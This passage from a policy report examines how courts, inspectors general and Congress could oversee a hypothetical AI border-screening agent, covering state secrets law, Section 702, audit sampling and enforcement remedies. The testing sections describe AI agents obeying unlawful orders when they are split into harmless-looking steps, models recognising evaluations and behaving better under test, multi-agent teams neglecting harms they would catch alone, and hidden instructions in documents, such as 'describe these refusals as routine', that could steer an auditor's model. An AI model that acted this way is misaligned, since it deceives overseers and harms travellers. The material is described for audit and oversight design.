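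The state secrets privilege is the government's strongest defence. It comes mainly from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber had crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the evidence matters more to the case, but shouldn't insist on reading the evidence if the danger of disclosing it is already clear enough. Decades later the families obtained the report, which described maintenance failures and said little about the secret equipment. A court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of how the bomber worked could have been sensitive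 in 1953.

Two rulings in March 2022 strengthened the privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California sued over an informant in their mosques. They relied on a law that lets a judge review surveillance records in private, and the Court held unanimously that this law doesn't displace the privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo wanted two CIA contractors to testify about his treatment in Poland. The location of the CIA's prison was widely known, but the Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm it. So even if a newspaper published version 212, the border agency might not have to admit that it was real.

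### A standing court for secret programmes

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue. Congress created it in 1978 to hear the government's requests for surveillance orders, and its judges normally hear only the government's side. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that, for surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702, the court approves a programme for up to a year at a time. It doesn't approve each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching what agencies collect. The court checks whether these rules comply with the law and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and takes past violations into account. The director's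 office says the court must also appoint outside advisers, who can argue against the government.

The court sometimes refuses requests. According to ODNI, in February 2025 it denied one concerning drug trafficking, then approved a new version in April.

Its weakness is that it learns about violations mostly from the government. According to a Brennan Center paper, Justice Department overseers found in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data for Americans without the searches being counted. Staff picked a case file, phone number or other account from a menu, which defenders saw as a way to narrow a search. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI turned the tool off after the department decided that the menu choices "resulted in queries of raw information".

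A senator told colleagues that the court found major compliance problems on March 17, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). According to government talking points cited in The American Prospect (2026), the court told agencies in that ruling to re-engineer their filter tools.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, repeats the privacy board's favourable finding that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5% of the time. If that rate held for all of the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, about 110 broke the rules. The rate is a big improvement on the past, but it can't include searches that nobody recorded.

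A court like this could suit the screening agent. The court could approve the agent's permissions and the kinds of instruction officials may give it, and require the border agency to report every breach, without any traveller having to prove anything first. But if the agency rewrites the instructions twice a week, judges who approve them once a year would miss about a hundred versions, so they would also need to see the changes.

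### When software searches without a "query"

Under Section 702, agencies may store Americans' messages to foreign targets. Much of the protection for those Americans applies when an officer searches the stored data, which the law calls a query. The officer needs a proper purpose and a reason based on facts before searching for a name. In 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court, held that the FBI must keep a record of each search term that identifies an American.

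Faiza Patel argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, July 2026) that language models undermine this rule because they match meaning as well as words. An officer could ask who is organizing a protest and get the messages of an American who never used the word "protest", even though nobody typed that person's name.

A small example shows how. The software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually hundreds of them. Here there are only two. The question is (0.8, 0.6). An American's message, "Bring the banners to the square on Friday", is (0.6, 0.8), and a message about a dentist is (−0.6, 0.8). To compare two texts, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

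- banners: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- dentist: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The software returns the message about banners because 0.96 is close to the maximum of 1. Even if it returns messages from 200 Americans, the official count of searches for Americans could be zero.

Patel sees similar problems with other safeguards. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst has to make a recorded request to learn who it is. A model that reads several reports together might work out the name without a request. Agencies are also supposed to delete most unreviewed data after five years, but a model could produce reasons for keeping it faster than any official could consider them.

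*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the Texas Law Review, describes two rulings in which the surveillance court considered automation. In 2023 the court let the NSA exclude "processing", such as labelling and sorting data by machine, from the definition of a query. The exclusion doesn't apply if the software shows the data to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes data on arrival but returns nothing until an analyst searches. The court gave one example of a harmful automated act, an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involved.

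The note defends this approach by arguing that information inside a machine harms nobody's privacy until something makes it observable. It also argues that the law effectively keeps AI from running searches on its own, because a search needs a factual reason in advance.

This answers part of Patel's objection. An agent that retrieved messages and acted on them would be making a query, even if no person read them. But her protest question is also a query, written by a person and perhaps for a valid reason, and it still wouldn't trigger the extra rules for Americans. The note also treats labelling as harmless, although a label such as "possible organizer" may determine whose messages an analyst reads. The rule would work better if agencies also had to record which Americans' messages each search returned, and to justify reading them at that point. Agencies often won't know who is American,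 so the record would have gaps.

The scale would also be different. If the screening agent ran one Section 702 search to vet each applicant, it would match the FBI's 2025 total in under four and a half hours. The searches would be about foreigners, so the rules for searches about Americans wouldn't apply, but some of the messages returned would be from Americans. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would repeal the expanded searches on travellers.

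### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved the current orders in March 2026 for a year. Companies must still comply with them, and the court still supervises the surveillance. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

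It might instead try to bypass the court. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Patel points out that no court supervises surveillance under Executive Order 12333, the existing order on foreign intelligence.

In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described a plan to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority takes over. Dozens of House members from both parties asked for a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (December 7, 2026).

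Two bills deal with AI directly. On September 17, 2026, Representatives Addison McDowell, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, introduced the FISA AI Reporting Act. It would require intelligence agencies to report to Congress on how they use AI under the surveillance law, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff's April bill, *S. 4402* (2026), would require a report within 120 days on every AI system with access to raw surveillance data, including its testing, its training data and what it can read. Before giving another system access, the government would have to notify Congress and the presiding judges of both surveillance courts and give them an assessment of whether the use is legal.

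Notifying the judges is the most useful part of the bill, because they could ask questions before the system reads anything. But the bill covers each "future artificial intelligence system", and an agency could say that an old agent with new instructions isn't one. The bill also doesn't ban any use of these systems.

### Few cases, late remedies

The screening agent turns away 800 people a day, or 292,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of them sued, courts would receive about 29 cases a year, and judges would dismiss some of those before seeing a log. People who sue also tend to have a lawyer, money or an organization behind them, so a fault that affects poor travellers from a small country may never reach a judge.

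Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how long a remedy can take. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and she sued a year later. The government fought the case for eight years and invoked the state secrets privilege. After a trial partly closed to the public, the judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round, ticking the boxes he should have left blank.

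Winning the legal argument may not help the person who made it. Agron Hasbajrami, arrested in 2011 on terrorism charges, challenged the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that each search must itself be reasonable. In a decision released in January 2025, a trial judge held that the searches in his case had needed a warrant, but she still let the government use the evidence because officials had relied on the law in good faith. A critique in Lawfare stresses that no other court has required a warrant for these searches, and the surveillance court disagrees with her.

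### The case for deference

Judges defer to the executive on national security partly because they know less about it. A judge sees one traveller's file, whereas an intelligence officer may know that three similar applications came from the same forger. If a federal judge wrongly lets a dangerous person in, other people suffer, and voters can't remove the judge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that predicting whether someone will be a security risk is a job for people trained to do it.

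Lawsuits can also leak secrets even when no one is careless. A man who suspects he is on the watchlist could sue just to see whether the government claims a privilege. If it does so only when the person suing is on the list, he can infer from the claim that he is listed. The government therefore has to refuse to confirm or deny whether someone is listed even in harmless cases, which looks like obstruction to an innocent traveller.

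Speed is another consideration. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the privacy board, told the Senate that Section 702 had proved indispensable and should be permanent, and called individual court orders "laborious". Supporters of requiring a warrant for searches about Americans reply that it needn't slow urgent work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) says the reform bill would require a warrant only for reading a message's contents, not for checking whether a person appears in the data, with an exception for imminent threats to life. It adds that the searches in Hasbajrami's case went on for months, which makes a claim of urgency hard to believe.

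These are good reasons for a judge not to decide whether a person on the watchlist is dangerous. They are much weaker reasons not to decide whether the screening agent searched the right record, followed its authorised instructions or refused people because of their home town. Judges routinely decide questions like these. The judge in the engineer's case could read versions 211 and 212 in private and rule the new line unlawful without learning anything about the source who prompted it.

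## Carrying out the audit

A court can decide whether the screening agent treated the engineer lawfully. An audit can find out how many other people it refused for the same reason, and whether it broke rules in ways no traveller has noticed. An inspector general's (IG's) team could work in this order:

1. Fix the question. "Did the agent refuse anyone in November for a reason the law doesn't allow?" is narrow enough to answer. "Is the agent fair?" isn't.
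2. Freeze the evidence. Copy the log, the model, the permissions and every version of the instructions, and stop any scheduled deletion. The watchlist's owner should save the list as it stood in November.
3. Check the log against records the border agency doesn't control.
4. Read a random sample of cases, and run automatic checks over all of them.
5. Replay disputed decisions on a test copy of the agent.
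6. Test the copy with invented applications and improper orders.
7. Interview the people who run the agent.
8. Report in a public and a closed version.

If officials learn which cases interest the auditors before the auditors have copies of the records, the officials have time to alter or remove them. Most interviews come late so that the auditors can compare the answers with what they have already read, but the auditors should talk to any whistleblower first.

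The third step has to come before any sampling, because a sample can't include a case that is missing from the log.

### What to measure the agent against

The main American guide to such audits is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, published in 2021. GAO drew on a two-day forum of experts, interviews and earlier guidance, and called something a key practice only if at least two independent sources described it as important. Each practice comes with questions to ask and procedures for gathering evidence. GAO grouped the practices under four principles, and an AI agent adds something to each:

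| Principle | What GAO looks for | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear goals and responsibilities; contracts that give access to data and models | Who can change the instructions and permissions, and who answers for each action |
| Data | Reliable and representative data | Everything the agent reads as it works, including text that could contain hidden orders |
| Performance | Results that fit the programme's objectives | Whether each step was allowed, as well as whether the final decision was right |
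| Monitoring | Reliability and relevance over time | Every change of model, instructions, tools or sub-agents |

GAO wrote the framework for the machine learning of its day, which mostly made predictions, but one of its examples is still a useful warning. Software that picked patients for extra care used past spending as a measure of medical need. Although it didn't use race, it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because less tended to be spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. An instruction to the screening agent could likewise single out journalists without using the word "journalist", for instance by mentioning press cards.

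Auditors also have to look at what staff do with a tool, whatever the agency calls it. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports that the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found the department's chatbots drafting clinical notes without the safeguards for high-impact AI. The department's patient safety reports had no category for AI, so searching them wouldn't have found the problem.

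### How many cases to read

If a share p of all cases contains a violation, the chance that n random cases include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% gives the number of cases to read. Each case has 12 log entries and takes two minutes to read, at ten seconds an entry.

| Violations | Random cases needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cases | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
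| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

The size of the log hardly affects these numbers, so one auditor can check for a fairly common fault among 14.6 million applications in under three weeks.

Even if the auditor finds no violations in 2,995 cases, the agent could still be breaking the rules in almost 1 in 1,000, which would affect up to 14,600 people a year. This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation.

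Random samples are nearly useless against abuse aimed at a few people. Suppose an official singles out 50 people among the year's 14.6 million applicants. The chance that a sample of 2,995 includes any of them is

1 − (1 − 2,995 / 14,600,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 1%.

For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 850,000 cases, which would take one person roughly 14 years.

If the agent refused all 50, the auditor can do better by sampling only refusals. There are 292,000 a year, and a sample of 2,995 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50. But the auditor might not notice anything wrong, because an unlawful refusal can look like any other when read on its own.

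### Rules that check every entry

To find targeted abuse, the team needs a program that tests every entry against fixed rules. At 100,000 entries a second, it would get through the year's 175 million in half an hour. Three rules would catch a good deal:

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal for a watchlist match must follow a search, in the same case, that returned a record with the applicant's name and birth date | An order to refuse 50 named people who aren't on the list | A false record that somebody added to the list |
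| Every watchlist search must be for a person with an open application | An official who uses the agent to look up a rival or a former wife | A search for someone who happens to be applying |
| After a change to the instructions, no group's refusal rate may rise by more than chance can explain | A new line aimed at one town | A line aimed at two or three people |

To see the arithmetic behind the last rule, suppose 50 people from the engineer's home town applied during the 19 days when the line about the town was in force. At the usual rate of 2%, the agent would refuse one of them on average. The probability of it refusing ten by chance would be about one in 20 million. Even if the program compared 10,000 towns, the probability of such a result in any of them would be only about one in 2,000.

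The threshold has to be this strict because a program that flagged every result with a 5% probability would flag about 500 of the 10,000 towns by chance. A real jump can also have an innocent cause, such as a forger who sells documents in that town, so a flag is only a reason to open the file.

Checking every entry can also protect confidentiality better than sampling. The program can run on the IG's classified computer, and people need to open only the cases it flags. If it flags 600, they read far fewer travellers' files than they would with a random sample of 2,995.

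The agency will learn roughly what the rules are, and officials may look for ways around them. The auditors can keep the exact thresholds secret and add new rules each year, applying the new rules to old logs as well.

### Replaying a decision

To find out why the agent refused the engineer, the team can rerun her case on the test copy. The copy needs the same model and instructions. It also needs the saved results of the original searches, because the watchlist has changed since November. It must have no connection to the real case system.

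Because the model's answers can vary between runs, one replay proves little. Suppose the team runs her application 20 times with version 212 of the instructions and 20 times with version 211. If the agent refuses her 19 times with version 212 and never with version 211, the new line is almost certainly the cause.

If the agent never refuses her with version 212 either, the log may still be right. An agent that refused her 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of approving her in all 20 replays. After 100 replays without a refusal, the auditors could put the rate below 3%. They should then suspect that the agent was running something else that night, and return to the attestations.

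### Testing with matched applications and unlawful orders

A matched test compares pairs of applications that differ in one trait. The team could copy 2,000 real applications, make the applicant an accountant in one version and a journalist in the other, and count the pairs in which the decision differs. Suppose the agent refuses only the journalist in 12 pairs and only the accountant in none. If profession made no difference, the chance that all 12 would go against the journalist would be (1/2)¹², or one in 4,096.

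*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. It tested 70 kinds of decision, varying the person's age, sex and race. In some settings, Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. The model is long out of date, but the test works on any agent.

It is difficult to change only one detail of an application. If the auditors change an applicant's home town but leave the old telephone code and school, the agent may refuse the application because its details don't fit together. Changing everything that goes with the town avoids this, but then the auditors can't tell which detail mattered.

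In the second kind of test, the auditors give the copy unlawful orders. They might tell it to refuse members of an opposition party, list everyone who attended a protest, or leave certain searches out of the log. They should word each order bluntly, then in official language, then split it into harmless-looking steps, and record whether the agent obeys, refuses or alerts someone.

An agent that obeys an unlawful order in a test hasn't broken the law, since the order wasn't real. But the agency then can't claim that the model's own refusals are a safeguard, and the auditors need to read the agent's instructions more closely. The wording that got the agent to obey belongs in the closed report.

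### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so auditors should assume that an agent can often spot a clumsy test.

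An agency can also cheat on purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A border agency could do something similar by adding one line to its agent's instructions, telling it to apply different rules to applications submitted from the auditors' login.

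The audit team can check whether the agent behaves differently when tested by comparing the test copy's decisions with the log of real ones. If the copy refuses 2% of last month's applications and the real agent refused 2.6% of the same ones, the team should find out why. The team can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recent applications, with ordinary spelling mistakes and realistic delays between steps. It can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although an agent may notice a test without writing anything about it.

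### Why teams of agents neglect problems

Testing the screening agent and its name-matching agent separately may miss faults that appear only when they work together.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent and a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers running the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases for no more than $1,000 a patient on average. That was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to either miss more cases or exceed the budget.

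Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested. When teams of agents used it, their software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An agency therefore can't use a good result on one job as evidence about another.

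The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis job, teams using Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Team members tended to keep to their assigned part even when they saw a harm they would have dealt with if working alone. Across the models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job but explained the recommender results much less well.

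Group chats and having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate opinion about an election. With one older model, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an ethics lead from outside the chain of command wrote more ethical ones than the single agent.

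All the models came from one company, and their goals were designed to conflict, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to a border agency. But auditors can still look for the same pattern. Suppose the name-matching agent returns "possible match, 60%" and the screening agent treats it as a match. Each has done its job, but neither has checked whether this is the right person. The auditors should run the matched tests and unlawful orders on the whole team, and ask which agent or official is responsible for the result.

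### Interviews and reports

The auditors should start the interviews by asking about what the log doesn't record, such as why officer 4471 wrote the line about the engineer's town, who asked for it, and whether anyone objected. They should hear this officer's account before showing what they have found, and interview the officer who approved the line separately. They should also talk to the people who handle complaints, who may have noticed a pattern months earlier.

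Interviewing the agent itself wouldn't help, because it would only write a new explanation from whatever the auditors showed it.

The closed report follows the rules for classified reviews and includes the case numbers, the thresholds and the orders that the agent obeyed. The public one can still explain the method. It might say:

> We read 2,995 cases chosen at random and found no unlawful refusals. Such refusals are therefore unlikely to exceed 1 in 1,000 cases, or 14,600 a year. Separate checks of every case found 41 unlawful refusals from one town.

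The first two sentences reveal nothing about the watchlist. The third may need to be delayed or made less detailed if naming the town would help someone identify a source.

### Why periodic approval fits agents badly

An audit describes the agent as it was when the auditors examined it. If the border agency changes the instructions twice a week, each version handles about 140,000 applications. To look for violations that occur in 1 in 1,000 cases, the team would have to read 2,995 cases for each of the year's 104 versions, or more than 311,000 in all.

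Government approvals have the same problem. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, combined a literature review with interviews of six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal one. From the literature they identified five dimensions of governing agents:

- implementation across departments, with clear responsibility for each part
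- evaluation of the whole system on the actual task before it goes live
- security against threats such as data theft and manipulated inputs
- visibility of what agents are doing, including while they work
- independent auditing, which checks the other work.

The officials said that a project team consults the data protection or cybersecurity unit when it starts a project, uses a new kind of data, adds a feature or moves to a new stage. The unit can veto the project. Once it approves, oversight largely stops until the next of these events. Some officials found the process so adversarial that they reduced a project's scope before showing it to the reviewers. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority specifically over AI.

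Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents produce too many events for this to work. If every change to the screening agent needed a three-week approval, six changes would be waiting at any time. Officials would probably stop improving the agent or stop reporting changes. The researchers would give more of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, with coordination from the centre.

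That is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, because a border officer is more likely than a data protection lawyer to notice a strange refusal. It is less suited to catching abuse, since the department that uses the agent may be giving the unlawful orders. The evidence is also thin. It comes from six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated. They mostly described ordinary digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are inferred from those.

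An IG can oversee the agent continuously without approving anything. The rule checks can run every night. The IG can spread the sample of 2,995 cases over the year, at about 58 a week, which one auditor can read in two hours. The full tests can wait until the agency changes the model, the permissions or a significant part of the instructions. This would catch the line about the engineer's town within days. An auditor who talks to the same managers every week may start to feel like a colleague, so the IG should rotate the staff who do this work.

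### Overseers who use AI

Overseers have far fewer people than the agencies they check, so many will want AI to help with the reading. Caputo proposes that legislators and judges use AI to question agency records. Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards. One evaluation could support thousands of decisions, so oversight wouldn't become more expensive with every case. Another proposal would require a new legal process when a model update effectively changes the rule the model applies.

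Deference to audit would give agencies a reason to test their agents properly, but also a reason to choose easy tests. It would be safer if someone outside the agency picked the test cases, and if deference ended when the agency changed the model.

Some overseers already use AI. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the VA's IG uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaires and notes of what inspectors saw. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that the office used Copilot Chat in a national review, which found that 64% of facilities didn't track involuntary mental health holds at all. The IG also found that Copilot Chat was one of the chatbots being used to draft clinical notes.

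The IG's criticism can still be right if its auditors use the same AI product as the agency, but sharing a product can cause problems. Two copies of one model may overlook the same fault. If the auditors use the agency's own installation, the agency may be able to read their questions and learn whom they suspect. An agency could also hide an instruction in a document, such as "describe these refusals as routine", and the auditors' model might follow it. For the screening agent, the IG would need a different vendor's model on a classified computer whose data the border agency can't read.

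GAO requires staff to review AI-generated content before using it in their audit work, and to base it on sources they can verify. As of March 2026, the tools GAO used regularly mostly sorted and extracted text. A generative AI tool for its staff was still a late-stage prototype. In its August strategy, GAO (2026) rated its progress as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels, in every area it assessed.

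Auditors can estimate what share of violations such a tool catches by planting known violations among the cases it reads. If it finds 16 of 20, it catches about 80%, so the team needs 3,744 random cases instead of 2,995 to have the same chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Twenty planted cases give only a rough estimate, so a careful team would plant more.

### Reports to Congress written with AI

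In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described loading documents into GenAI.mil and having it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). When the interviewer asked about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), Michael answered that "there's risks in everything", mentioned training, written policies and guardrails, and compared the risks to those of a web browser. He didn't describe any check on a report's accuracy.

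The number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress is a real problem. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* says the department owed around 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and that Michael thinks only a handful of people read them. If each took 200 hours, AI could save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff. TechRadar also says staff are expected to review what the AI writes.

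If a report contains 300 factual statements, checking each for one minute would use up all five hours available for that review. Committee staff may then have their own AI summarise the report, in which case a false figure could pass from the agency to a legislator without anyone comparing it with the evidence.

The danger is greatest when the report is about an AI agent. Suppose the border agency has a model summarise the screening agent's log for Congress, and the summary leaves out the refusals from the engineer's town. This could happen by accident, because 41 refusals are easy to miss among 292,000. An official could also bring it about deliberately by asking for a summary that "focuses on overall performance".

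Congress could require each report to state where the agency used AI, name the official who checked the facts, and link every figure to a source that cleared staff can open. The agency should also keep the prompts and drafts. Committee staff could then check a random sample of statements. If one in ten is wrong, checking 29 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and they could probably do that in an afternoon.

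## Correcting an agency that misuses its agents or refuses to cooperate

The auditors who found 41 unlawful refusals can't reverse any of them. GAO and inspectors general (IGs) can only advise the border agency to change the screening agent's instructions and reopen the cases. If the agency won't do so or doesn't hand over the log, someone with more power has to act. Most of the stronger remedies depend on the president or his Justice Department.

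| Remedy | Who can use it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | GAO, IGs | Months or years |
| Public finding | GAO, IGs, committees | Days after the report is ready |
| Suspension of the agent | The agency, the president, a court | Hours once somebody orders it |
| Condition on funds | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Up to a year |
| Subpoena | Committees; IGs against contractors | Days to issue, often years to enforce |
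| Criminal referral | Committees, IGs | Years, if prosecutors act at all |

### Advice, publicity and suspension

Recommendations work when the agency agrees it has a problem. Agencies usually carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, though they were slow to start on those about AI inventories. Recommendations work better when an auditor can check whether the agency has followed them, as with "reopen these 41 cases by 1 March".

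Publishing a finding adds pressure on an agency's leaders. After the Justice Department's IG reported in December 2019 that the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained 17 significant errors and omissions, the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective steps. But publicity has little effect on leaders who don't mind the criticism, as GAO found with the agencies that refused to cooperate with its audit of DOGE.

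Suspension is the quickest remedy, because an administrator can revoke an agent's login in minutes. M-25-21 leaves each agency to suspend its own non-compliant systems, which the IRS apparently didn't do. Congress could let an IG suspend an agent, but the law now keeps IGs out of running programmes, with good reason, because they would later have to audit their own decisions.

### Withholding money

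Congress can refuse to pay for an agent, or withhold money for something officials value until they cooperate. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon supplied unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. By then the Pentagon had begun showing some footage to selected members of Congress. Travel was a good target because cutting it annoys officials without weakening the country's defences, whereas cutting the screening agent's budget would mostly punish travellers.

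An official who spends money in a way Congress has forbidden breaks the Antideficiency Act, which carries up to two years in prison. The Justice Department seems never to have prosecuted anyone under it. Officials who certify payments can be personally liable for illegal ones, which may worry them more than the risk of prosecution.

### Enforcing a subpoena

A committee can issue a subpoena in a day. If an official ignores it, the full House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt and send the case to the US attorney in Washington. By law, the prosecutor has a "duty" to put the case before a grand jury, but the prosecutor works for the president. Since 1984 the Justice Department has maintained that it needn't prosecute an official who withholds material because the president has claimed executive privilege. When the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt in June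 2024, his own department declined to prosecute two days later. Republican administrations have protected their officials in the same way.

Prosecutors are more willing to charge people who defy congressional subpoenas after the White House changes hands. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying subpoenas about the attack on the Capitol. After Trump became president again, the Justice Department stopped defending both convictions.

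The House can also sue, which is slow. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021 under a settlement, 774 days later. In that time the screening agent would refuse

774 × 800 ≈ 619,000 people.

The courts never finally settled whether the House could bring that suit. A statute lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but it generally excludes suits against executive officials who refuse to comply in their official capacity.

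In theory, either chamber of Congress can send its own officers to detain someone, but neither has done so since 1935. In July 2024 the House considered fining Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day instead, but voted it down 210 to 204.

A private company is easier to compel than an agency, because the Senate's statute covers it and it can't claim executive privilege for itself. If the screening agent's vendor holds a copy of the log, a Senate committee should subpoena both the vendor and the agency. The administration could still intervene to claim the privilege.

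### Criminal referrals

An IG who finds signs of a federal crime must report them to the attorney general. Committees may refer cases too, but prosecutors don't have to act on any referral. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, for example, after his department's IG found that he had misrepresented to Congress his reasons for adding the census citizenship question.

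The Carter Page investigation, by contrast, led to a prosecution. The IG discovered that an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had altered an email used in preparing a surveillance application. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 and received probation. The administration was attacking that surveillance, so it had a strong incentive to prosecute him.

Destroying an agent's log to obstruct an investigation can carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so someone who deleted the log in January 2027 could be charged as late as January 2032, three years into the next presidential term. That risk should make a nervous administrator hesitate, unless the outgoing president issues a pardon.

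### What the new Congress can change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their committee chairs will have subpoena power. The chairs can also make formal requests to GAO, so the SEC could no longer object that a request came from the wrong members. Agencies that cited lawsuits or the burden of answering can still use those excuses. A committee could also support GAO by subpoenaing the same records.

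The new majority can set the agenda for hearings. Senator Elizabeth Warren was already demanding hearings in June over the administration's rush to adopt military AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The new Senate can also reject the president's choice to head GAO, unless the outgoing Senate confirms him first.

The president will still control the Justice Department and can still remove IGs and veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and most bills already need 60 votes in the Senate. Spending bills give Congress more leverage because the government can't operate for long without them. Democrats could add a condition about the screening agent to one of those bills, but they would have to risk a shutdown. House subpoenas also expire at the end of each Congress, so an agency could avoid complying with this one's by stalling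 until January 2029.

### Making the consequences automatic

Congress can avoid many of these fights by writing the penalty into law beforehand. The agent would lose its authority unless somebody certified that the agency had produced the logs, so the agency would have to act to keep the agent running.

How well a certification rule works depends heavily on who does the certifying. The Nunn–McCurdy law requires a weapons programme to end if its costs rise far enough, unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and meets other tests. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel missile even though its estimated cost had risen by 81%, to about $141 billion. Few programmes have ended under this law, because the department that wants the weapon also certifies it.

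The Constitution rules out some of the alternatives. Congress can't give a committee the final say, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must use legislation to change people's legal rights. A certificate from GAO would be legally risky. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that GAO's head, the comptroller general, whom Congress can remove, may not carry out the laws, and that ordering budget cuts counted as doing so. An IG's certificate is legally safer because IGs belong to the executive branch, but the president can dismiss them.

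The law also has to state exactly what stops, because surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. Shutting down the whole screening agent wouldn't be a credible threat, because the agency would declare an emergency every time. Deciding 40,000 applications a day at ten minutes each would take officers 6,667 hours, the work of about 833 full-time staff. Taking away only the agent's power to refuse people would require about 17 officers, which is enough of a burden to make handing over the log the easier choice.

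A clause for the screening agent could read:

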